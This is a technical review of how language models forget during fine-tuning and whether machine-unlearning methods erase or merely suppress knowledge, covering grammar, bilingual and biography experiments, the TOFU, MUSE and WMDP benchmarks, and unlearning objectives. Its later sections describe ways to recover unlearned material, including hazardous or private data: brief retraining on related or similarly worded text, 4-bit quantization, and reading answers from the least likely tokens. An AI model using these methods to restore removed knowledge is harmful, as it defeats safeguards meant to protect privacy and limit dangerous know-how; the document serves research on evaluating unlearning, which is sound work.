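In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on a grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways. In a tiny grammar of this kind, P can be written "ab" or "cd", Q can be written "ba" or "cc", and every sentence is either PQ or QP. A network trained on these sentences learns to treat "ab" and "cd" alike, because a Q follows both. If training then continues without "cd" and "cc", the only sentences left are "abba" and "baab", so the network has to stop writing "cd". But when given "cd", it may still treat this as a P and continue with "ba".

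The main experiment used 24 symbols and four levels of rules, so one symbol at the top expanded into 16 letters at the bottom. Each symbol could be written in six ways. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million weights on all the rules for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six ways to write each symbol and trained the network for up to 10 million more steps on text that used only the remaining three. This text contained no new rules, so the network only had to stop using half of the old ones.

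To measure use, they had the network write sequences and counted how often it applied a deleted rule. To measure representation, they replaced one kept rule in a sequence with a deleted equivalent and compared the network's activations for the two versions:

$$q=\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original sequence, $x'$ is the version with the deleted rule, and $\hat h$ is the list of $d$ activations, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the original sequences. If $q$ is close to 1, the network represents the two ways of writing the symbol similarly. If the network no longer treats them as equivalent, $q$ falls towards its value when a different symbol is swapped in.

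At first the network applied deleted rules half the time. This share soon fell to nearly zero at all four levels, beginning with the lowest, while $q$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until about the time $q$ fell, the network could also still interpret a context written with the deleted rules, and it predicted a continuation in the kept rules almost as well as is theoretically possible.

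A fall in $q$ doesn't prove that the information is gone. The network might start to represent "cd" differently from "ab" but still consistently, and a probe trained on examples of "cd" could identify it. Luo and colleagues trained their probes only on kept rules, so those probes would miss this case.

They also retrained the network on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning. After the output had changed but before the representations had, the network relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than a network with random starting weights learned them. After the representations had also changed, it kept this advantage only for the top level. This is some evidence of erasure, though it comes from a single run. Part of the early advantage may have come from the rules kept during fine-tuning, which the comparison network had never learned.

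Rules at the lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights, no matter when retraining began. A network with random weights learns these rules in very few steps, but the fine-tuned network first has to reverse its strong tendency to avoid them. Relearning at every level also began to slow while the probes were still nearly perfect, so the loss of representations was not the only cause of the slowdown.

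Luo and colleagues suggest that language models whose lost abilities return with a different prompt are in the period between the two changes. This may be right, but prompting their grammar network with old material did not bring back the old output. When they gave it the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it still represented that half correctly but generated the second half almost entirely from kept rules.

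### A steady push and a random walk

The learning rate, $\eta$, affects the two changes differently. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly $\eta$, however large or small its gradient is. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction is random each time, most of the movement cancels out and the weight typically ends up only about $\eta\sqrt t$ from where it began. After 10,000 steps, that is 10,000 times the learning rate in the steady case and 100 times in the random one. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance $D$ is then

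$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta}\qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\Bigl(\frac{D}{\eta}\Bigr)^2$$

The fine-tuning text consistently penalises deleted rules, so it steadily pushes the output away from them. Luo and colleagues propose that noise damages the representations of those rules, because each step uses a different random batch of text and the small errors this causes add up. In their account, the text on average neither protects nor damages the representations.

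With a tenfold lower learning rate, the output should therefore take 10 times as long to change and the representations 100 times as long. Suppose a network stops using the old rules after 100 steps and loses their representations after 100,000. At a tenth of the rate, these changes would take 1,000 steps and 10 million steps, so the second would take 10,000 times as long as the first instead of 1,000 times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three rates spanning a factor of ten. The output curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the rate, and the curves for $q$ coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the rate squared.

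The same reasoning may help explain why a low learning rate causes less forgetting at equal performance on the new task. By the time the output has finished changing, after about $D/\eta$ steps, the random drift has reached about $\eta\sqrt{D/\eta}$, or $\sqrt{D\eta}$. A tenfold lower rate therefore reduces the drift to about a third. The step count also agrees with the finding of Marek and colleagues that halving a low rate roughly doubles the steps needed to learn new material.

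An inverse-square law doesn't by itself establish a random walk. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) found that under ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, the weights take about $1/\eta$ steps to reach the region where the loss is lowest, then move around within it over about $1/\eta^2$ steps. In one of their cases, the noise slowly moves the weights in a definite direction, towards flatter parts of that region, and this also takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps. Luo and colleagues have better evidence for randomness, since the weights' distance from their pretrained values eventually grew with the square root of the number of steps. If the weights had moved in one direction, that distance would have grown in proportion to the number of steps.

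They also tested whether the representations were changing because training kept suppressing the deleted rules, by altering the loss to ignore any wrong letter the network already considered very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but $q$ fell just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither this pull nor weight decay, which also shrinks old classes in image classifiers, changed how quickly the output adapted, but strong weight decay made the representations disappear sooner.

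The exponent probably depends on the training method. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how fast random sampling moves representations in a simple linear network that has already learned its task. With ordinary gradient descent, the rate of drift grows with the cube of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower would make drift 1,000 times slower. Drift was also slower for inputs that the network saw often. Deleted rules never appear in the fine-tuning text, which may be why training did not preserve them.

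Luo and colleagues can't fully explain the faster change either. They found that the time to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ grows roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of ways of writing each symbol that they kept. When $k$ is 3, rules at level 4 should take about five times as long to suppress as rules at level 1. This matches the gradient at the first step, which is weaker for higher levels. But a simplified network whose outputs could change only in proportion to its weight changes reproduced the timing at level 1 and was too slow at higher levels.

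### Forgetting French

To find out whether ordinary language behaves like the grammar, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then trained it on English only. Well before step 100 of this second stage, the model had almost stopped writing French. To check what it still represented, they compared its activations for a French sentence with its activations for the same sentence after shuffling all but the first and last words. Similar activations would mean that the model no longer distinguished a sensible sentence from a jumble, and they became similar only after about 100 steps.

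The relearning test is the most informative part of this experiment because it compares the bilingual model with one trained only on English from the start. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model recovered its French almost at once when it trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as the model that had never learned French, so by this measure its French was close to erased. Both models learned French faster than a model with random weights, since English shares much of its structure with French.

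Results were similar when French was the language they kept. The changes in output and representation also followed the same order with English and Turkish, which share much less grammar. However, each result comes from a single fine-tuning run. Luo and colleagues also did not report how the timing depends on the learning rate in these models, so random drift is still a guess at why the French was lost. The gap was also much narrower than in the grammar. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps, the model went from recovering French almost immediately to having to relearn most of it.

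Their evidence from larger models is weak. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code stripped of certain formatting choices, such as tabs for indentation or an older way of inserting values into text. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". A formatting choice may be a poor test, though, because the models had seen huge amounts of code, and indenting with tabs hardly requires a separate ability that fine-tuning could erase.

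### Facts that return without practice

In the grammar and bilingual experiments, the suppressed output did not come back on its own, but Palit and colleagues found a case where it did, in the language model that lost and partly recovered its invented biographies. They had pretrained the model on two groups of 2,000 people each, A and B, and split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, between the groups. For example, Boston might be a possible birthplace only for people in A. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

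When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly and steadily forgot both A and B. When they came only from B's half, recall of A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. Even at 12%, the model ranked the correct answer first among A's half of the answers for 86% of the facts. It could still mostly tell the people in A apart, but it now ranked answers from B's half above theirs.

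To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory, which maps a key (the question about a person) to a value (the answer). All keys have something in common, just as all questions about birthplaces are worded in similar ways:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that every key shares, $e_i$ is a random part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the key is shared. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length (the normalization), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to score the possible answers.

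Training on a new fact changes an old fact's hidden state in proportion to the overlap between their keys, as in the example of interference with two weights. In many dimensions, random parts barely overlap, so the overlap between any two keys is about $\alpha$. Whatever the new facts' errors have in common therefore moves every old hidden state in the same direction:

$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$$

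where $\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$ is the average error of the new facts, measured at their hidden states. At the start, the new facts' errors do have something in common, because all their answers are in B's half and the model also expects answers from A's. The resulting common shift favours B's half for every question, including questions about A. If new answers come from both halves, these errors largely cancel and recall does not collapse.

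The collapse comes early because the shared part of the errors acts much faster than the parts specific to each fact. In the simulation, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The error on one fact affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the average error affects every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, 64 times as much. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns the answers.

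Recovery depends on the normalization. Because every hidden state has a fixed length, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. If the two are at right angles and the shift grows as long as the specific part, rescaling reduces the specific part to $1/\sqrt2$, or 71% of its former length. In the simulation, it lost about a third of its length. Palit and colleagues derived an equation for the size of the shift, $s$:

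$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\,\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{specific}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of the specific part before rescaling and $d$ is the number of dimensions. $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is how strongly the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current guesses, and $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ is the same quantity for the specific parts.

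Early on, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is positive because the shift moves the guesses into the correct half. The specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ is negative and the shift grows further, which weakens those wrong answers. Once all guesses are in the correct half, shifting further along the shared direction no longer helps, and $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ drops to about zero. As the model learns the individual answers, $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ turns positive. The shift now weakens correct answers, so training shrinks it, and because all facts share it, the old facts become readable again. Without normalization, the equation reduces to $ds/dt=\alpha\gamma_{\text{shared}}$, in which nothing reverses the shift. In simulations without normalization, the old facts never returned.

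At the lowest point, the simulated model recalled 17% of A's facts. Removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction raised this to 100%. Around 1,000 steps into fine-tuning, recall was 55%, and the same removal raised it only to 91%. The remaining loss, which Palit and colleagues call erosion, comes from small changes specific to each fact, which nothing reverses. Recovery is also incomplete because the force that reverses the shift weakens as errors on the new facts disappear, and because the output layer remains partly biased toward B's half.

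Replaying a few old facts can counter the shift but has little effect on erosion. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. This resembles the recovery of unpractised pairs that Hinton and Plaut found in 1987, except that here replay prevented part of the loss.

The transformer trained on biographies behaved similarly. Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in answer scores over A's facts for each attribute, then subtracted it from every score, and the collapse disappeared. A single correction for everyone's birthplace can't supply any particular person's birthplace, so the facts must have survived. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but by then the model always recalled 36% to 44% of the new facts. The recovery thus seems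 to depend on learning the new facts rather than on the number of steps. With only 125 new people instead of 500, it didn't begin until the model recalled 89% of the new facts.

### Removing one direction from OLMo 2

Palit and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion weights, pretrained on ordinary text. They took 422 old facts from an existing collection, such as which company makes a particular product, and the model recalled 87% of them. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real but little-known products and their manufacturers. In both cases, they chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones.

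With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then partly recovered and later declined again. With real products, recall fell less steeply but never recovered, and it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. An invented name gives no hint of the person's employer, so the shared direction soon stops helping. The name of a car model does suggest a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new answers and training does not reverse the shift.

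The common shift should account for the strongest pattern in each weight update. The researchers took the change in each of 112 weight matrices since the start of fine-tuning and removed its top singular direction, which is the single rank-one matrix that captures as much of the change as possible. As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size. Recall of the old facts was as follows:

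| New facts | Step | As trained | Top direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Much of the steady decline with real products was therefore suppression, even though it looked like ordinary forgetting. More training did not reverse it, so anyone relying on recovery during training to identify suppression would have missed it.

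After 400 steps, removing the top direction also lowered recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% with invented people and from 100% to 66% with real products. The edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, though. When the researchers compared edited and unedited models that both recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

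The random control is rather weak. In matrices this large, a random direction has little to do with anything the model computes, so the control mainly shows that the size of the edit isn't what matters. Removing the second or third strongest direction would have been a harder test. The edit also restores part of the original weights. The old facts about invented people partly returned during training, which is independent evidence that they survived, but the case that facts about real products survived rests on the edit.

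### Random drift or fact-specific changes

In both studies, old representations keep their arrangement relative to one another during the early stage. Luo and colleagues found that the representations stayed intact, while Palit and colleagues found that they moved a long way. Both findings can be true because the measure $q$ subtracts the average activation at each point in training, so it can't detect a shift that all inputs share.

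Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to the random choice of training examples and hold that it has no preferred direction, whereas Palit and colleagues attribute it to the content of the new facts. Each new key overlaps a little with some old keys, so learning the new answer pulls those old facts towards it. In their simulation, when the model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact, a pattern that pure noise would not produce.

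Varying the learning rate could help distinguish erosion from random drift. Palit and colleagues' analysis assumes smooth, noise-free training, in which the learning rate changes only the speed. At a tenth of the learning rate, erosion should take 10 times as long, whereas random drift under Adam would take 100 times as long. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate to study the timing and depth of the collapse, but did not report how it affected the speed of erosion.

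Both explanations may be right, but for different material. A fact has one correct answer, so once the model has learned it, the error nearly vanishes and further training on it changes the model more slowly. Grammatical text and ordinary prose always allow several continuations, so their gradients stay noisy however long training lasts. Fine-tuning on real documents, which contain facts within open-ended prose, would probably cause both kinds of loss.

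Each account is also incomplete. The main grammar experiment only narrows the training text. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the network had to relearn parts of the grammar, and the simple description in terms of two timescales no longer applied. Palit and colleagues can't explain why higher learning rates make the collapse deeper. They also acknowledge that their two sets of new facts differ in more than whether names hint at answers, so it is still uncertain why old facts returned in one case and not the other.

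### From small models to large ones

Research on models with a billion weights suggests that slow random drift does not fully explain forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four such models, from the OLMo, Hubble and Gemma families, to follow instructions. At the same loss on the new task, higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the models' representations further from their original directions. In the OLMo model they examined most closely, the rotation in a single step was roughly proportional to the learning rate, and much of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training, too soon to be explained by noise that builds up over a very long run.

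Rofin and colleagues suggest a different reason why lower learning rates preserve more. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far the representations rotate but less than doubles the reduction in loss, so larger steps cause more rotation for the same amount of learning. This is consistent with the grammar results, because a rotated representation may still hold all its information. But it means that an inverse-square law from a network with 12.6 million weights is a poor basis for predicting when a large model will lose an ability.

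The order of events seems more likely to carry over to other models than the timing. Output changed before representations did in the grammar and in both bilingual models, and OLMo 2 still held many facts that it no longer gave. The number of steps between suppression and erasure varies too much to use as a guide. One bilingual model lost most of its advantage in French within 1,000 steps, while the model trained by Zheng and colleagues kept nearly all its old facts through a far longer run. Larger models with spare capacity tend to forget less, which might lengthen the interval, but nobody has measured this directly. A useful experiment would fine-tune a model with several billion weights at three or four learning rates, save copies during training, and measure how quickly each copy relearns the old task compared with a model that never learned it.

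## Machine unlearning and whether current methods erase or suppress

In machine unlearning, developers try to make a model forget something. They usually fine-tune it briefly and stop once it no longer gives the unwanted answers. But the grammar network, the bilingual models and the biography model all stopped giving old answers well before they lost the underlying knowledge, so a method that stops at this point seems more likely to suppress knowledge than to erase it.

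The main reasons to unlearn are privacy, copyright and safety. A model may have memorised someone's address, and European law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. It may also be able to reproduce a novel, or contain information that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can work out one person's insurance number from another's, so private data are fairly easy to separate from everything else a model has learned. Hazardous knowledge, however, overlaps with ordinary science, and a model without the dangerous facts might reconstruct some of them from harmless ones.

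### Three objectives

Most methods minimise a loss with one part for the forget set and one for the retain set. Gradient difference uses the ordinary next-token loss for both, but reverses its sign on the forget set:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GD}}=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after input $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the retained material. Without the second term, the method is plain gradient ascent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that gradient ascent alone reduced a model's score on retained material to zero. One reason is that a logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already very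 unlikely.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with its original version, whose probabilities are $p_0$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\Bigl[\log\bigl(1+r^{\beta}\bigr)\Bigr]\qquad\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Developers often add a retain term to this loss too. Without that term, the loss's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta=1$, falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore almost stops once the answer has become unlikely, which protects the rest of the model but leaves little further training to remove whatever produced the answer.

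Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations $h$ at one chosen layer instead of on the answers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\bigl\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\bigr\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\bigl\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\bigr\|^2$$

The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a fixed random direction $u$, with $c$ setting the length. The second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values $h_0$. Training changes only the weights at or near the chosen layer. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the unwanted subject comes up, but their own weights are the same as before. (By Yoon, Jun and No's definition, RMU is not unlearning at all.)

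None of these objectives measures what the weights store. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score of the answer "Paris". Training can bring the total to zero by weakening that unit or by making another unit subtract 5. Both changes give the same loss, but only weakening the unit removes what it stored.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested whether unlearning had erased or suppressed facts about celebrities in Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion weights. They estimated each unit's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. For most methods, influence against the right answer grew more than influence in favour of it shrank, so unlearning had mainly suppressed the facts rather than erased them.

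They then retrained the Llama models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on other questions from the set that the models had been getting wrong. Accuracy rose from 0% to 53% for models unlearned with RMU, 48% with gradient difference and 18% with NPO. Random guessing would score about 33%. A model that had lost the facts could reach that level just by no longer avoiding the right answers, so only the RMU and gradient difference results are good evidence that the facts survived.

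### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks dominate research on unlearning in language models.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where the model learned it | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter novels | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | General training | No |

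TOFU has 20 questions and answers for each author, 4,000 in all, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Its main measure, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a rewording of the right one. Researchers then test statistically whether the unlearned model's truth ratios differ from those of a retrained reference model, and report the p-value as "forget quality". A high score means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the models are alike, especially when the forget set has only 40 questions.

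MUSE has six criteria, which *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) lists. The model should not recite the text, know its content, or reveal that it trained on it. It should keep its other abilities, and the method should cope with large forget sets and with repeated requests. The privacy criterion uses the retrained model directly:

$$\text{privacy leakage}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

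AUC measures how well someone who sees only a model's probabilities can tell the forget set from similar text the model never trained on. The ideal leakage score is zero. A score far below zero means the model still gives the forget set high probabilities, as it would text it trained on, while a score far above zero means those probabilities are suspiciously low.

The reference model also shows when a score is too low. Before unlearning, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the news articles. The reference model, which never trained on those articles, scored 33.1, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. After NPO without a retain term, the unlearned model scored 0.0, but it also scored 0.0 on articles it was meant to remember.

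WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *OpenUnlearning* (2025). Researchers count unlearning as successful when accuracy falls towards 25%, the level of guessing, and use a broad knowledge test to check for other damage. WMDP has no retrained reference, because making one would require pretraining the model again without the hazardous material. It is still the closest of the three to what developers need, because it tests knowledge from pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, such knowledge generally came back more readily than facts added by fine-tuning.

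### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to restore unlearned material with text that does not contain it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then made it unlearn this material by training it on substitute answers. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". After they retrained it on passages from the same material, leaving out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger" again. When unlearning had been brief, this kind of retraining restored the missing name in more than 70% of tests, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

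The TOFU result is more convincing because no model could guess an invented title. After gradient ascent, a small model no longer named *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of the dataset's invented authors. Retraining it on questions about another of his books brought the title back. The success rate fell when retraining continued past 40 steps, so testing only a long run would have underestimated what the model had kept.

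To find out why this works, Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, the model followed "Anthony" with "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but had not broken the link between them, so restoring the first name brought back the second.

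The success rate was 9% when a random string of characters replaced the lists, and 20% when lists of women's names replaced them. More closely related text therefore seemed to work better, but it is unclear from these experiments what kind of relation matters.

### Similar sentences rather than similar topics

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that when further training on harmless text restores unlearned knowledge, the text's sentence structure matters more than its topic. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the same topic as the unlearned material restored the most. But BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the same-topic text's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler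 text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

They then made a Llama model unlearn ten of the TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names after retraining on either of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, and included the missing names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test, and included none of the missing names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, only the second set restored any names, and it did so within a few steps of retraining.

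To measure similarity between two sentences, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{edits}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. The average similarity to the test was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

The probable reason is that all the answers began with a similar phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". As unlearning continued, the loss on this phrase rose more than the loss on the names. The model had mostly unlearned how to begin the answer, and training on any text with the same beginning could restore this. This resembles the experiment with "Anthony" and "Mark". When Yoon, Hong and colleagues varied the wording of the forget set before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, which supports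 their explanation.

But the two retraining sets differ in more than sentence structure. The questions in the set that worked also had the same kind of answer, a full name, so the retraining may have restored the ability to look up names rather than a sentence pattern. Retraining on questions about names in very different sentences would help separate these explanations. Sentence structure also seems unlikely to explain the effect of "Lorem ipsum", whose similarity to the Harry Potter test was only 0.18. The other texts scored hardly any higher. Perhaps almost any further training weakens a shallow block.

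### What rounding the weights brings back

Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuations match the text of the novels, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model | Before compression | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
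|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |

Compression adds no text, and it hardly changed the retrained model's score, so it cannot be the source of the other models' knowledge of the novels. On the news articles, 4-bit compression changed privacy leakage after gradient difference from 87.1% to −99.1%, almost the same as the original model's −99.8%. On average, models unlearned with methods that protect retained material kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression.

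The explanation is rounding. Compression moves every weight $w$ to the nearest point on a grid:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)\qquad\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the spacing of the grid. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning changed another weight from 0.30 to 0.31. With 4 bits, the spacing is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the spacing is 0.00625, so 0.30 stays the same, 0.31 rounds to 0.3125, and the two values remain different. Unlearning makes small changes because developers use very low learning rates to protect the rest of the model. The benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the pretraining of Llama 3 8B.

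Rounding doesn't erase every small change, because some weights lie near a boundary. A change from 0.345 to 0.355 becomes a jump from 0.3 to 0.4. If every weight moved by 0.01, about one in ten would jump, each by ten times its real change. Rounding therefore turns many small, coordinated changes into a few large ones, and it undoes the unlearning only if those few don't have the same effect. Rounding is more likely to undo the unlearning when the changes are tiny compared with the grid spacing. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set, 4-bit compression no longer restored the novels after NPO.

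Compression doesn't always work. Hu, Tian and colleagues found that on its own it restored little of the invented private data that their models had unlearned. They recovered much more by examining the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, a model produced nonsense when they asked for a person's postcode. They considered only the letters or digits that could come next in a Canadian postcode and always took the least likely one. This gave 97% of the characters correctly, while the same procedure got nothing from a model retrained without the data. (The paper says that it recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes, but its measure counts characters, and only five people's postcodes were in the forget set.)

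Gradient ascent had made the correct characters so unlikely that their position at the bottom of the model's ranking identified them. NPO was harder to reverse, perhaps because it stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is unlikely. But NPO had also removed less, and a wider search for the NPO model's most likely postcodes still came closer to the correct ones than random guessing did.

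### Four outcomes of unlearning

Unlearning can also damage the whole model, which makes a low score on the forget set even harder to interpret. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, therefore classify its outcomes in two ways. Unlearning is catastrophic if accuracy also collapses on the retain set. It is reversible if brief retraining roughly restores the original accuracy on the forget set.

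Their main experiments used two models. The forget set was scientific abstracts and computer code for Yi-6B, which has 6 billion weights, and mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B. In many runs, the model handled 100 removal requests in a row. Besides accuracy, they measured changes in the model's representations with CKA and similar tools. Before unlearning, Yi-6B's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table gives its accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining.

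| Outcome | Method and learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, 0.000003 | 48.9%, then 79.8% | 58.6%, then 64.6% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1%, then 80.0% | 6.2%, then 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% |
| Apparently irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient difference on selected weights, 0.00004 | 27.8%, then 31.5% | 51.4%, then 53.5% |

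The second row is probably the most useful, because a model that can hardly do anything appears to have lost its knowledge. In a similar run, accuracy on the forget set was zero. Compressing the model to 4 bits, rewording the prompts and providing worked examples restored essentially nothing, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78%.

In the third row, retraining restored neither the abstracts nor the model's other abilities, so this is poor evidence that unlearning had erased the abstracts in particular.

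The fourth row shows the result developers want, but its test was much weaker. For the first three rows, Xu and colleagues retrained on the forget set itself, but for the fourth they used an equal amount of unrelated text. Unrelated text had raised accuracy to 65.7% in the similar run that ended at zero, so its failure in the fourth case is some evidence of a deeper loss. Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion weights gave similar results. However, Xu and colleagues did not try the forget set on any of these models, although a tenth of it had brought the earlier model back to 67%. They call these cases only "seemingly irreversible".

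Xu and colleagues suggest that how much a model's representations change predicts whether it will recover the unlearned knowledge. They average the activations at each layer, measure how far this average moves in the plane where the original activations varied most, and average the distances over all layers. Higher learning rates generally produced larger distances and less recovery. But the cut-off depends on the model, so the distance alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular model's knowledge would come back. Yi-6B recovered almost fully from a distance of 31.7, while a Llama model with a distance of 33.9 stayed at 0.2%, and another Llama model's forgetting looked irreversible at 14.3.

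### Tests that teach, and suppression that is good enough

Retraining on the forget set may teach its content again. Xu and colleagues' strongest evidence against this is that the model also recovered when retrained on unrelated text, which can't have taught it the missing abstracts. But a model can predict much of a scientific abstract it was never trained on, just from general patterns in scientific writing. Some of the recovery may therefore be a return of general ability. The accuracy of a model that never trained on the forget set would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

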